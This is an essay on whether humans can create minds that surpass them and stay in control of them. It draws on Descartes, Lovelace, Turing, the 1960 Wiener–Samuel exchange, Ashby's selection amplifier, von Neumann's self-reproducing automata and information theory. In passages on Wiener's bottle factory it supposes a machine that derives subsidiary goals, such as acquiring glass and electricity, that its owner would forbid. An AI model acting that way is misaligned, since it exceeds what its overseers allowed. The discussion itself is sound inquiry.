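# Can people create artificial minds better than their own, and can they keep control of what they create?

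## The sceptical view and the questions it contains

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the making of machines that do mental work, such as playing chess, translating a letter or writing a program. Since the first such machines ran, people have doubted that one could be better than its builders. They reason that a machine has only what its builders gave it, so it cannot surpass them.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, attributed to "the man in the street" the view that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in. He rejected it entirely in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), but people still hold it. "It's all code," writes the columnist Jerry Hildenbrand in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, and the programmers do all the thinking. A writer at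 The Blaze calls it a "naïve hope" to expect better intelligence from machines than from the humans who made them. Mind Matters (2025) applies a version of the view to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, arguing that they search and summarise superbly but do not understand what they process and cannot create. Dorf on Law's *What If Intelligence Cannot Be Created Artificially (I Ask Innocently)?* (2026) questions whether anyone can make intelligence artificially at all, while disclaiming any expertise in technology. Many people agree with at least part of the sceptical view. When Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults, 61% thought it likely that AI will go on improving but never surpass human intelligence.

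Sceptics often make two separate claims. The limit claim is that a maker cannot make something better than itself. The foresight claim is that makers cannot tell in advance what qualities their creation will have. These claims are in tension, because if a creation can contain only what its makers put into it, we would expect them to have a fair idea of what it will be like.

Neither claim mentions control, meaning the maker's power to correct, stop or withdraw a creation after it exists. Yet Wiener noticed that people often took the slogan about machines to mean that a man-made machine must always remain subject to man, open at any moment to interference and a change of policy, and so they laughed off the dangers. The slogan does not imply such control, as some ordinary objects show.

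### Three independent questions

A machine can be far stronger than its makers and still be predictable. A tower crane lifts loads that no builder could move, but engineers can calculate beforehand what it will carry at each reach, and the operator can stop it. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics whose papers appear in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, estimated that a workman of his day had a thousand horsepower available and could produce about a tenth of one with his own muscles, a ratio of ten thousand to one.

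A double pendulum is one rod swinging from the end of another. It is a toy, hardly better than its maker at anything, and physicists know its equations of motion exactly. But when it is released from high up, nobody can predict its position for long, because a tiny difference in the starting angle keeps multiplying. Suppose the gap between two nearly identical releases grows tenfold every second. Measuring the starting angle ten times more exactly then extends the forecast by one second, and measuring it a thousand times more exactly extends it by three. So even when the maker of a simple thing fully understands it in principle, its behaviour can be impossible to predict in detail. The pendulum is also easy to control, since a person can stop it by hand.

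Being able to predict what something will do does not guarantee control over it, just as a mind's superiority does not make it impossible to predict. A camper knows roughly how a campfire will behave, spreading to dry fuel and moving faster in wind, but the fire can still get out of control even though it has no mind. A gunner can calculate where an artillery shell will land but cannot call it back once it has been fired.

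Answering one of the three questions therefore does not answer the others. The questions can still affect one another in practice, and Wiener's main worry was a link of this kind. Machines act faster than people, so human criticism of a fast machine may come long after it could have helped, like the reaction of a driver who has already hit the wall. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the body does not report its own position. Similarly, a maker can keep the power to act but lose the information needed to know when to act, and control requires both.

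Wiener also suspected that control gets harder as machines get more intelligent. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, and he supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated duller Roman masters. This is a guess about how minds behave rather than a consequence of what the words mean, so evidence could support or refute it.

Even if the limit claim were true, it would not show that a creation is safe. Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier, even though the factory is no cleverer than the owner, who could have closed it at any time. Hildenbrand takes a similar position on AI. He denies that machinery is intelligent but thinks AI could lead humanity towards extinction because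 of what people will do with it.

A good part of the public also seems to hold both views. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. The two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both likely. This is weak evidence that they believe both, because majorities rated all five of the poll's predictions likely, including the destruction of humanity, and some respondents may have tended to agree with whatever they were asked.

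### What "better" can mean

The claim that people cannot create minds better than their own is already false if "better" is left unqualified. *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on the writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, points out that schoolchildren use calculators thousands of times better at arithmetic than they will ever be, and hardly notice. Anyone defending the claim has to say in what way the created mind cannot be better.

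The least disputed way for a machine to be better than its makers is to be faster, giving the same answers in less time. It may also be more accurate, making fewer mistakes on the same questions. It may be better at one task, such as chess, or at most of the tasks that people do, which is a much larger matter and depends on who chooses the tasks. Wisdom is harder to define, but it includes knowing which tasks are worth doing and when one's own judgement is likely to fail. A morally better machine would treat others better than its makers do, and speed is not evidence of that in machines or in people.

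Sceptics usually grant that machines are faster than people, but nothing more. The writer at The Blaze allows that AI is "better" only in that it organises more information faster. *Why machines may never be smarter than us* takes a similar view of a computer that discovered new winning strategies in a game. It argues that the machine was no smarter than a person but had the resources to try more untested plays, and that human players soon understood the new strategies and adopted them. This argument has some force, since trying a million moves is different from seeing why one of them works. But granting speed concedes more than it seems to. Wiener observed that machines which do not transcend human intelligence in any way may still transcend people "in the performance of tasks", and he thought their speed would defeat human control.

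The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, raises a different objection, that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. She objects to treating better performance at particular tasks as superiority to humans in general. A reader can accept this and still ask whether a machine writes better software than the people who built it.

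Public opinion also depends on what "better" means. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults to compare AI with people (*Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*). On factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. The figures were 33% and 28% for complex reasoning, and 25% and 37% for creativity. The answers depended as much on whom AI was compared with. AI led the average toddler by 45 percentage points and the average college professor by one. These opinions do not measure what any machine can do, but they show that "better than humans" is unclear without saying which task and which humans.

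Evidence that a machine is better than people in one sense does not show that it is better in the others. Winning at chess shows only that a program is better at chess. Failure in one sense also does not rule out success in another, since a machine with no wisdom might still outperform its makers at most of their paid work.

### How training differs from writing a program

"It's all code" was once a fair description. In an ordinary program, a person has written out what the machine should do in each case. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets a customer leave a tip because somebody programmed it to. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was largely this older kind of program. *Where AI Provides Value* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that it succeeded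 by calculating a dozen or more moves ahead.

Most AI systems are now neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic loosely modelled on the brain. A language model of this kind turns words into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called parameters, and adds up the results. It repeats this through many layers, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next word. A large model can have billions or even trillions of parameters, and its predictions depend on their values. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, so they begin with random ones and improve them through an automatic procedure called training.

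One step of it goes like this. The network receives a snippet of text, say "The capital of France is", and at first gives the right next word a probability of perhaps 1%. A formula turns this into a score for how wrong the network was. The usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability, which comes to about 4.6 for 1%, about 0.7 for 50% and zero for complete certainty. A separate algorithm then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that score, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

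new value = old value − step size × slope of the score

The cycle then repeats with another snippet, trillions of times. The classic version of the algorithm is called stochastic gradient descent. "Gradient" refers to the slope, and "stochastic" means that each step uses a random sample of the data. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra, who studies what goes on inside such models, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of this algorithm, adapting a famous remark about biology and evolution.

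Learning to predict text is the first stage of training. The lecture slides *How models are made* describe a second stage, in which developers shape the model's behaviour with reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward. The model produces an answer, a person or another program scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to give the model the right answer. For a sum with a known result, a checking program can reward any method that reaches the correct number, including one that no person has shown the model.

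Designers choose the procedure, and the behaviour results from it. According to Amodei, they decide the network's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm. He compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species and sets up the trellis but does not determine the exact shape. People find this hard to accept of a manufactured thing. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, attributes this difficulty to a habit of assuming that whatever humans have designed must ultimately be explicable in mechanical terms.

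Researchers can read every parameter in the network and record the activity of every component, but Quanta Magazine reports that these numbers still do not explain the network's behaviour. In some experiments, researchers switched off part of a model and found that other parts changed their behaviour and took over its function, although no engineer had written in a repair mechanism. Researchers can explain some of what happens inside a model. Amodei describes how they traced the steps by which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas: "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

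All this weakens the picture behind the everyday slogan, because the makers supplied a procedure and a great deal of data, and no one wrote the behaviour down. It does not refute the limit claim, since a mind that people grow may still turn out worse than their own. It gives the foresight claim a plausible mechanism, but only up to a point, because a developer who trains a model on French text can be confident that it will produce French. A company can keep some control without understanding the model, because it can shut down the computers that run it. Correcting one unwanted behaviour without changing the rest of the model is harder, and understanding the model would help a great deal with that.

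### What AI can do, and what each kind of evidence can show

By the end of 2026, trained networks play the best chess in the world and predict the structures of proteins, work for which the creators of the AlphaFold2 model received a Nobel Prize. They have also changed programming and weather forecasting. The pace of progress is clearest in mathematics. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a column sceptical of the industry's idea of intelligence, Mukunda (2026) notes that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem only three years after saying its models were good at grade-school arithmetic. The problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, had stumped mathematicians since the 1930s, and the models took 88 hours to solve it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that a mathematician working with Anthropic's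 model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. These achievements are in particular tasks, including some at which every human had failed, and do not measure wisdom or moral character.

How far such feats count against the sceptic depends on the form of the claim. The limit claim is that no maker can ever do a certain thing, so a single machine that outperforms its builders refutes it for the sense of "better" in question. The same machine may be little evidence about foresight or control. An argument from principle, if it is sound, would settle every case, including machines that nobody has built yet. A mathematical theorem is more secure than either, but it covers only the quantity it defines, and someone still has to show that this quantity is what people mean by intelligence.

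By changing one ingredient at a time in controlled experiments, researchers can find out why a learner overtook its teachers and under what conditions it fails to, which a famous victory cannot show. However, a small laboratory task may be a poor guide to a large commercial model. Testing the claim about foresight requires forecasts that people wrote down before the result was known, because almost everyone finds an outcome obvious afterwards. Foresight comes in degrees, so it is useful to know how often makers were wrong, in which direction, and about what.

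Stories such as those of Prometheus and Frankenstein are evidence about people, not about how often real creations escape, because an author decides how the creature turns out. A story can still describe a way of failing that engineers had not thought to check. Histories of past technologies have the advantage of describing real events, including cases in which makers tried to withdraw a product and could not. But historians write more about the disasters than about the many inventions that behaved as expected, and anyone who argues from these histories to AI has to show that the technology resembles AI in the respect that matters.

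## Arguments from principle that a maker cannot exceed itself

The belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it resembles an older, more general rule about causes. The French philosopher Descartes based a proof of God's existence on this rule in his *Meditations* (1641), writing that there must be "at least as much in the cause" as in the effect. He reasoned that an effect must get whatever it has from somewhere, and a cause cannot give what it does not have. Descartes found in himself the idea of an infinitely perfect being. He was not perfect enough to be the source of that idea, so he concluded that a perfect being must have caused it.

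The university lecture *Descartes, Meditations IIIa* compares this kind of argument to inferring from the Amsterdam postmark on a friend's postcard that the friend is in Amsterdam. People trust that inference because they have experience of postmarks, but Descartes thought anyone could see by reason alone that his principle was true.

Under the principle, a cause may contain a quality "formally", meaning in the same form, or "eminently", meaning in some higher form, so a clock's designer need not resemble the clock. In a reply reprinted in *From Objection I (Caterus)*, Descartes applied the principle to a person who has the idea of a machine with every imaginable intricacy. He argued that the idea must have come originally from a cause in which all that intricacy really existed.

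Descartes's principle in the *Meditations* that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect supports a narrower claim than that a maker cannot exceed itself. Descartes ranked things by how much reality they have, with God at the top, finite substances such as a mind or a stone below, and the properties of those substances at the bottom. A genius and a dunce are both finite minds, so they have the same degree of reality. Descartes calls knowledge "only an accident", meaning a property, of a thinking substance, and he thought it far harder for a thinking thing to emerge from nothing than for it to learn what it does not know. Read strictly, the principle does not stop a duller mind from making a cleverer one, though it does rule out a thinking thing whose causes do not think.

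Parents seem to be an obvious problem for the stronger conclusion that a maker cannot produce a mind better than its own. Isaac Newton's father, for example, could not sign his own name. Descartes answered that his parents had not produced him as a thinking thing. They had only given certain dispositions to the matter that his mind inhabited, and the mind itself came from God. On this view, an engineer would be in the same position, arranging matter that would think only if God added a mind to it. So the Cartesian case against thinking machines depends on the view that minds are not made of matter. Without that view, parents do make minds, sometimes better ones than their own.

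### Life from lifeless matter

Descartes circulated the *Meditations* to other scholars and published their objections with his replies. The Second Objections, which the friar Marin Mersenne collected, offered flies and plants as a counterexample. They seem to come from sun, rain and earth, which have no life. Life is nobler than anything lifeless, so here an effect has something its cause lacks.

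Descartes told his critics in *Objections I and II, and Replies* that either animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, or their further perfection comes from elsewhere and the sun, rain and earth are not their complete cause. He believed the first, since he regarded animals as a kind of machine. He thought it unreasonable to doubt an evident principle because of flies, whose causes nobody understood.

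He was right to distrust the example, because in 1668 the Italian physician Francesco Redi put meat in jars and found that maggots appeared only where flies could reach it. Evolution is a much better counterexample. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a 1964 book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener describes the facts on which natural selection rests. Offspring resemble their parents but also vary in ways that their own offspring can inherit, and some variants survive better than others. Over billions of years this process led from single cells to human beings, though nothing in it understood what it was making. Robert Beverley MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, found this absurd and complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it".

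A defender of Descartes can say that single cells were not the complete cause of the human mind, because sunlight, climate, predators and a huge number of early deaths also played a part. The principle may survive this way, since nobody knows how to add up the reality in all these causes and compare it with a human mind. But an engineer is not the complete cause of a trained machine either. The data and the results of millions of trials are also causes, so a rule about complete causes does not limit what an engineer can make.

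### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the argument its best-known form for computers in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The engine, she wrote, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's abilities, but elsewhere in the notes she suggested that it might compose elaborate music.

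The British mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in a 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Goncalves (2020) traces this test to Turing's controversy with the physicist Douglas Hartree, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Hartree had quoted Lovelace's remark and added that it did not show that a machine could never learn. Turing agreed that she had not shown a learning machine was impossible, though she had no evidence of one.

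Some people take Ada Lovelace to mean that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing doubted that humans could either, because nobody can be certain that their original work did not come from what their teachers taught them or from following well-known general principles.

Some people take Ada Lovelace to mean that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, largely because he had calculated hurriedly or carelessly. He thought the sceptics were assuming that a person who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, even though the rules determine the answer.

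Surprise is weak evidence against the claim that makers cannot create something better than themselves. A double pendulum can move in ways its maker didn't predict, but that doesn't make it better than its maker. Turing's reply that machines often surprised him works better against an assumption behind the claim, that people who put something into a machine must know what they have put in.

Turing also suggested writing a program like a child's mind and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He compared the search for a good child program to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, people aim for a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment.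 Turing thought Lovelace's sentence sounded strange when applied to a machine that learns. The sentence remains true if the order is "learn from these games", but a person can give that order without knowing how to play well.

Turing also asked whether an idea put into a machine must always have a limited effect, like a hammer that strikes a piano string and gets one note, then silence. He compared the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile, where the disturbance dies away if the pile is below a critical size but keeps growing if the pile is larger. Turing thought that most human minds were below the critical size, and he asked whether a machine could be made that was above it. This was only an analogy, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

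Creative Computing (1977), a magazine read by hobbyists, rejected both the claim that a computer can behave no more intelligently than its programmer and the claim that the programmer can accurately predict its behaviour. Any intelligence in a computer would have to come from its program, but the program could make the computer's behaviour depend on the task and on signs of its own progress.

### The 1960 exchange in *Science*

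In an essay on automation published in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, that some already did, and that this can make them both useful and dangerous. His main example was a checkers program at IBM that revised its method of judging positions based on past games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a machine could be markedly better than its programmer. People who had played against it found originality in its tactics and even in the weight it gave to different aims.

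He conceded to the sceptics that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better than any machine. He also accepted that people might eventually be able to understand the elements of any machine they make. But this could take years or generations, so he feared that criticism would come too late.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer whom the machine had beaten, replied in the same journal that September. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Newspapers covered the dispute. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, which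 is unsympathetic to Wiener, reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline about IBM experts who saw no threat from electronic brains.

Wiener rejects the slogan entirely and Samuel repeats it, so they literally contradict each other, but "put in" can refer to a procedure or to the skill that results from it. Samuel was right that the procedure came from him, since he put in the rules of checkers and a way of improving. Wiener was right that the machine's skill exceeded Samuel's. Samuel could not have put in that skill because he did not have it, and Wiener reports that Samuel, by his own account, was no checkers expert to begin with.

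Wiener came close to saying this himself in *God and Golem, Inc*. He granted that in one sense the designer builds all of a machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But he argued that the designer need not have foreseen every new habit the machine acquires. If Samuel had foreseen them all, he "should have no difficulty in defeating his own creation".

Accounts differ on how long the program kept its advantage. Wiener says it beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period, but that Samuel could win again after some instruction and practice. Burck (1964), in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, says the program "now consistently beats him". Either account is enough for Wiener's thesis, which requires only one period in which the program had the advantage.

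Samuel did not think losing to his program showed much. He told Burck that it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He thus conceded that a machine can be better at one task, but denied that it is better in any deeper way.

He also made his own argument for the limit claim, saying that instructing a machine in the art of being intelligent seems to take "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than duplicating the intelligence in question. In Burck's example, a programmer who wants a computer to write as well as Shakespeare would first have to decide exactly what makes Shakespeare so good, then turn the answer into extremely detailed rules, and might need more talent than Shakespeare had. This is a reasonable argument about programs in which somebody writes every rule by hand.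 It does not apply to training, in which nobody writes the rules of good prose, and it hardly applies to Samuel's program. Samuel had to understand something about how a machine could learn, but he did not need to be better at checkers than the machine became.

Samuel's point about intentions is stronger, but Wiener's warning does not depend on machines having a will. The bottle factory in Wiener's essay does exactly what its owner asked for. Samuel's account even helps explain the danger. Suppose an owner tells a machine to maximise bottle output, and the machine works out that it needs more glass and electricity. Getting them becomes a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense. The machine has derived it correctly, but the owner might have forbidden it if asked.

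Samuel wrote that anyone who thinks a machine can produce something that was not put into it must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. His colleagues Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, came close to the second belief. They argued that genes program a person at birth and that everything afterwards depends on how the person absorbs and uses life's inputs. If they were right, everything Samuel produced also came from what was put into him, and this did not prevent him from surpassing his teachers.

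Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly about control. According to Burck, Samuel expected machines to become more like the brain only as people understood thinking better, and he expected people's control over them to grow with that understanding. Wiener thought understanding would often come too late. Whether it comes in time is a factual question, and Samuel's answer assumes that engineers must understand an ability before they can build it.

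Samuel did make an exception for a machine as complex as the brain, which people might one day build and which might act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about the brain's connections to copy them. Yet the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had already built the Perceptron, a machine whose connections grew stronger automatically after successful responses. Today's neural networks also learn without anyone having copied the brain's wiring. Samuel's reason for expecting people's control to keep up with their machines is therefore much weaker, although this alone does not show that people have lost control.

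Two decades later, Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. In draft comments on one of Wiener's early papers, he called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines are dangerous because they embody human stupidity, not because they have a will of their own. But Wiener's later view was closer to this than Samuel acknowledged. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that machines could get the upper hand, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

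### Ashby's selection amplifier

In 1956 Ross Ashby tried to show exactly how a machine could exceed its designer. His paper in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* treats solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy. Ashby takes a trigonometric equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from 50 possibilities, and calculates that the random turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell it out in code more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles may write the same equation, but is not a mathematician, because the child writes wrong equations just as readily. Ashby says the child becomes less productive and more selective with mathematical experience.

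Ashby answers the critic who says that a machine can do no more than its designer, because it can select only what the designer made it select. He compares this critic to a medieval engineer who knows about levers, cogs and pulleys, and who would say that no machine can amplify a man's power because none can give out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps every wheel in a factory turning.

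The stoker uses a little energy from his muscles to lift coal into the furnace, where the coal burns and releases its own energy, which turns the wheels. Lifting a kilogram of coal by one metre takes about 10 joules, and burning it releases something like 25 million. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when it burns.

Ashby proposed doing the same with selection. His idea, known as selection amplification, uses a small choice by the designer to set off a much larger choice by the machine. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. The directors of a large firm appoint a personnel manager, who selects the staff.

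He measured the gain with an example about a plumber. A man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to call Green. A choice among N equally likely possibilities amounts to log₂ N bits, so his choice is one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The man's 1-bit choice has led to a selection more than fifteen times as large.

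The extra selection has a source, as the stoker's extra energy does. It comes from the directory, which somebody compiled. Without it, the secretary could only guess. The example therefore shows that the man at the desk did not need to know the number, but not that a machine can find something nobody knew.

Ashby's homeostat comes closer to that. He built it from four electrical units that affected one another, and its goal was to keep four needles stable at their central positions. Whenever they were not stable there, the machine drew new internal settings from a table of random numbers until they were. Ashby had chosen the goal and the mechanism, but he had not foreseen in detail which of the table's roughly 300,000 combinations would work. A critic might object that he had also supplied the table, so he pointed out that a designer could use a noisy vacuum tube as the source of variation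 instead.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* makes the same contrast with chess. A program can be no better than its programmer if the programmer lists all the good moves, but it can become better if it examines more alternatives, records its successes and failures, and decides better and faster than the programmer could.

This shows only what is possible in principle, and Ashby knew that a blind search could take far too long. He imagined a problem with a thousand parts, each of which could take a hundred values. Testing every combination at one per second would take a number of years with almost two thousand digits. If the machine could settle each part separately, it would need only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day. Most real problems lie between these extremes.

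Searching is also easier when small changes in the settings produce small changes in the result, because the machine can then improve step by step. Neural network training uses this. Ashby thought that evolution had benefited from it too, and he saw a very close formal similarity between Darwinian selection and his machine's.

The designer still has to choose the goal. Ashby's example of a goal was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A machine that found a way to meet these conditions would have solved the problem as he set it, but he might still have hated living in that society for a reason he had not thought to list.

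### Whether randomness can add anything

Ashby had defended an earlier version of the idea in March 1952 at one of the Macy conferences in New York, where researchers from many fields developed cybernetics. He asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, which he distinguished from beating the designer. A player who looks three moves ahead can build a machine that looks seven moves ahead and lose to it every time, but the machine is only doing more of what its designer already knew how to do. To outplay the designer, it would need better strategy and deeper ideas. In Ashby's terms, Samuel's later explanation of his defeats means that his program beat him but did not outplay him.

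Ashby proposed using random variation with feedback. The machine would try ways of playing that nobody had designed and keep those that led to wins. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener during the war, objected that randomness adds no information. A random source does not favour good chess moves over bad ones, so connecting it to a machine cannot by itself teach the machine anything about chess.

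A combination lock shows what Bigelow and Ashby each got right. Suppose a lock has a thousand possible combinations, and someone who does not know the correct one designs a machine that dials at random until the lock opens. The machine then has about ten bits of information (log₂ 1,000) that its designer never had. Bigelow was right that this information did not come from the random dialling, which only supplied combinations to try. A machine that tried every number in order from 000 to 999 would do just as well. But Ashby was right that the machine could end up with knowledge its designer lacked, because it gets information from the lock, which responds differently to the correct combination.

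The editor's introduction to Ashby's papers in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* draws a similar conclusion from his 1952 article on the chess player. Ashby's question bears on the Argument from Design, a traditional argument for God's existence that assumes a machine can show no more design than its designer put in. A machine that learns from experience can show more, and according to the introduction, its true designer is the human designer together with the environment that sends it information.

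The environment's contribution is harder to see in chess. The moves and the rules determine the result of a game, and the designer gave the machine the rules. If the machine practises only against copies of itself, Bigelow could say that no information about chess has come in from outside. But Turing's point about consequences applies here too, because the designer did not know what followed from the rules and the machine had to play many games to find out. Whether the machine now contains more information than its designer put in depends on which mathematical definition of information one uses.

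## What mathematics does and does not rule out

In December 1949, John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design early computers, asked whether a machine could build one more complicated than itself. He raised the question in lectures at the University of Illinois, which were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). By "complication" he meant roughly the ability to do difficult and involved things. He admitted that this was vague, and he counted parts as a crude measure.

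He noticed that people can easily convince themselves of either answer. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it and rules for assembling it. This suggests that products must be simpler than their makers. But living things make others like themselves, and some simple organisms have had far more complicated descendants through evolution.

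### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a container among an unlimited supply of loose parts. There are about a dozen kinds of part, including rigid girders, switches and "muscles" that contract. The machine has three components. The constructor, A, can build any machine X from these parts if it has a coded description of X, written φ(X). The copier, B, duplicates descriptions. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off. When someone supplies φ(X), three things happen:

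1. C starts B, which turns the description into two copies.
2. C starts A, which builds X and uses up one copy as it goes.
3. C attaches the other copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

The result is X together with its own description. If X is the machine A + B + C, it has reproduced:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The parent loses its own description in the process, but it could keep one if the copier made three copies instead of two.

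In von Neumann's design, the constructor follows the machine's description as a set of instructions, and the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. The machine therefore doesn't need a description of its description, and so on for ever. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

A small change gives a more complicated offspring. Suppose the description includes an extra device, D, that the parent does not have:

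(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) produces (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

The offspring has every part its parent had, plus D, and it will pass D on. So machines are not limited to building things simpler than themselves.

A sceptic can object that somebody had to write the description of D. Von Neumann agreed that a description of X is as complicated as X, so if an engineer wrote it, the machine only carried out the engineer's plan. But he also considered mutation, a random change to a single element. A change to the part of the description that covers A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. A change to the part for D gives a different device, D′, which later generations inherit. If D′ happens to be more complicated than D, nobody designed the increase.

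Nothing in this makes D′ better than D. Something has to select the good changes, as Ashby's machine did when it kept the ways of playing that won. In a manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann was cautious about whether machines could evolve from less efficient to more efficient types, because nobody had defined "efficiency" clearly enough for a proof.

He did conclude that there is a threshold of complication. Below some minimum number of parts, a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. Above it, a machine can build others as complicated as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts but had no good estimate. The threshold concerns only what a machine can build, so a machine above it need not be intelligent, and its descendants need not become more complicated. It does explain why the limit claim seems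 so obvious to people who think of machines like lathes, for which the claim may well be true.

### Two limits on information

Von Neumann had no proper measure of complication. Mathematicians have exact measures of information, and two theorems about these measures sound much like the limit claim.

The first is the data processing inequality. Suppose that some data Y come from a source X, and that a computer works out Z from Y alone. Then

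I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Z) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. Processing data cannot add information about where they came from. If a camera blurs a number plate so badly that a 3 and an 8 look identical, no software can recover the right digit from that photograph. A second photograph might settle it, and in the same way a pupil with several teachers can sometimes outdo each of them by taking a majority vote.

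The second theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. If a program turns an input into an output, then

K(output) ≤ length of program + length of input + c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The first million digits of π look complicated, but a short program prints them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. Most long sequences of coin tosses have no such program. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by even ten bits.

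Neither theorem limits how good a machine can be. The first concerns information about a source, but a lot of skill is working out what follows from information one already has. The second concerns Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how hard an object is to compress. This has little to do with quality, since a page of random letters has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a page of *Hamlet*.

In chess, for example, a short program can define perfect play. It lists every legal move from the current position, then every reply, and so on until every line of play has ended in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from these endings to classify each earlier position. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. All other positions are draws. The program then picks a move that keeps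 the best available result.

A competent programmer could write a program in a few pages that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game, so perfect chess has a low Kolmogorov complexity. In this sense, the programmer has already put all the information needed for perfect play into the machine. But nobody can play perfect chess, because the search requires too much computation. In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second would need 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

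Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point about AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules and the learning procedure are easy to describe, so by the two standard measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet after thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, it had megabytes of learned parameters and played better than any human. Finzi and colleagues attribute this paradox to the standard theory's assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. Someone with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from AlphaZero's training, because they could work out how to play well from the rules alone.

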